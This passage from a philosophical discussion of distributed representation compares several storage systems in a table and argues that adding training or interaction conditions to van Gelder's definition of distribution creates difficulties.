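| System | Shared parts? | How it retrieves a content | Do similar contents affect each other? | Origin |
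|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic network | Partly | Following links | Only through facts they share | Usually a designer |
| The numeral 72 | Fully, in decimal | Repeated division | No | A rule of arithmetic |
| Decision tree | Partly | A series of questions | Only through questions they share | Learning from examples |
| Eight-weight memory | Fully | One weighted sum for each output | Yes, by the formula above | A fixed storage rule |
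| Trained network | Often, to varying degrees | Weighted sums, layer by layer | Usually, but the formula no longer holds exactly | Learning from examples |

Each addition also creates a problem for van Gelder. A condition on training would exclude optical storage and memories whose weights a designer set by formula, and his definition was supposed to cover both. A condition on interaction would keep those memories, but it would make the way contents affect one another essential to distribution, which van Gelder defined by shared resources alone.
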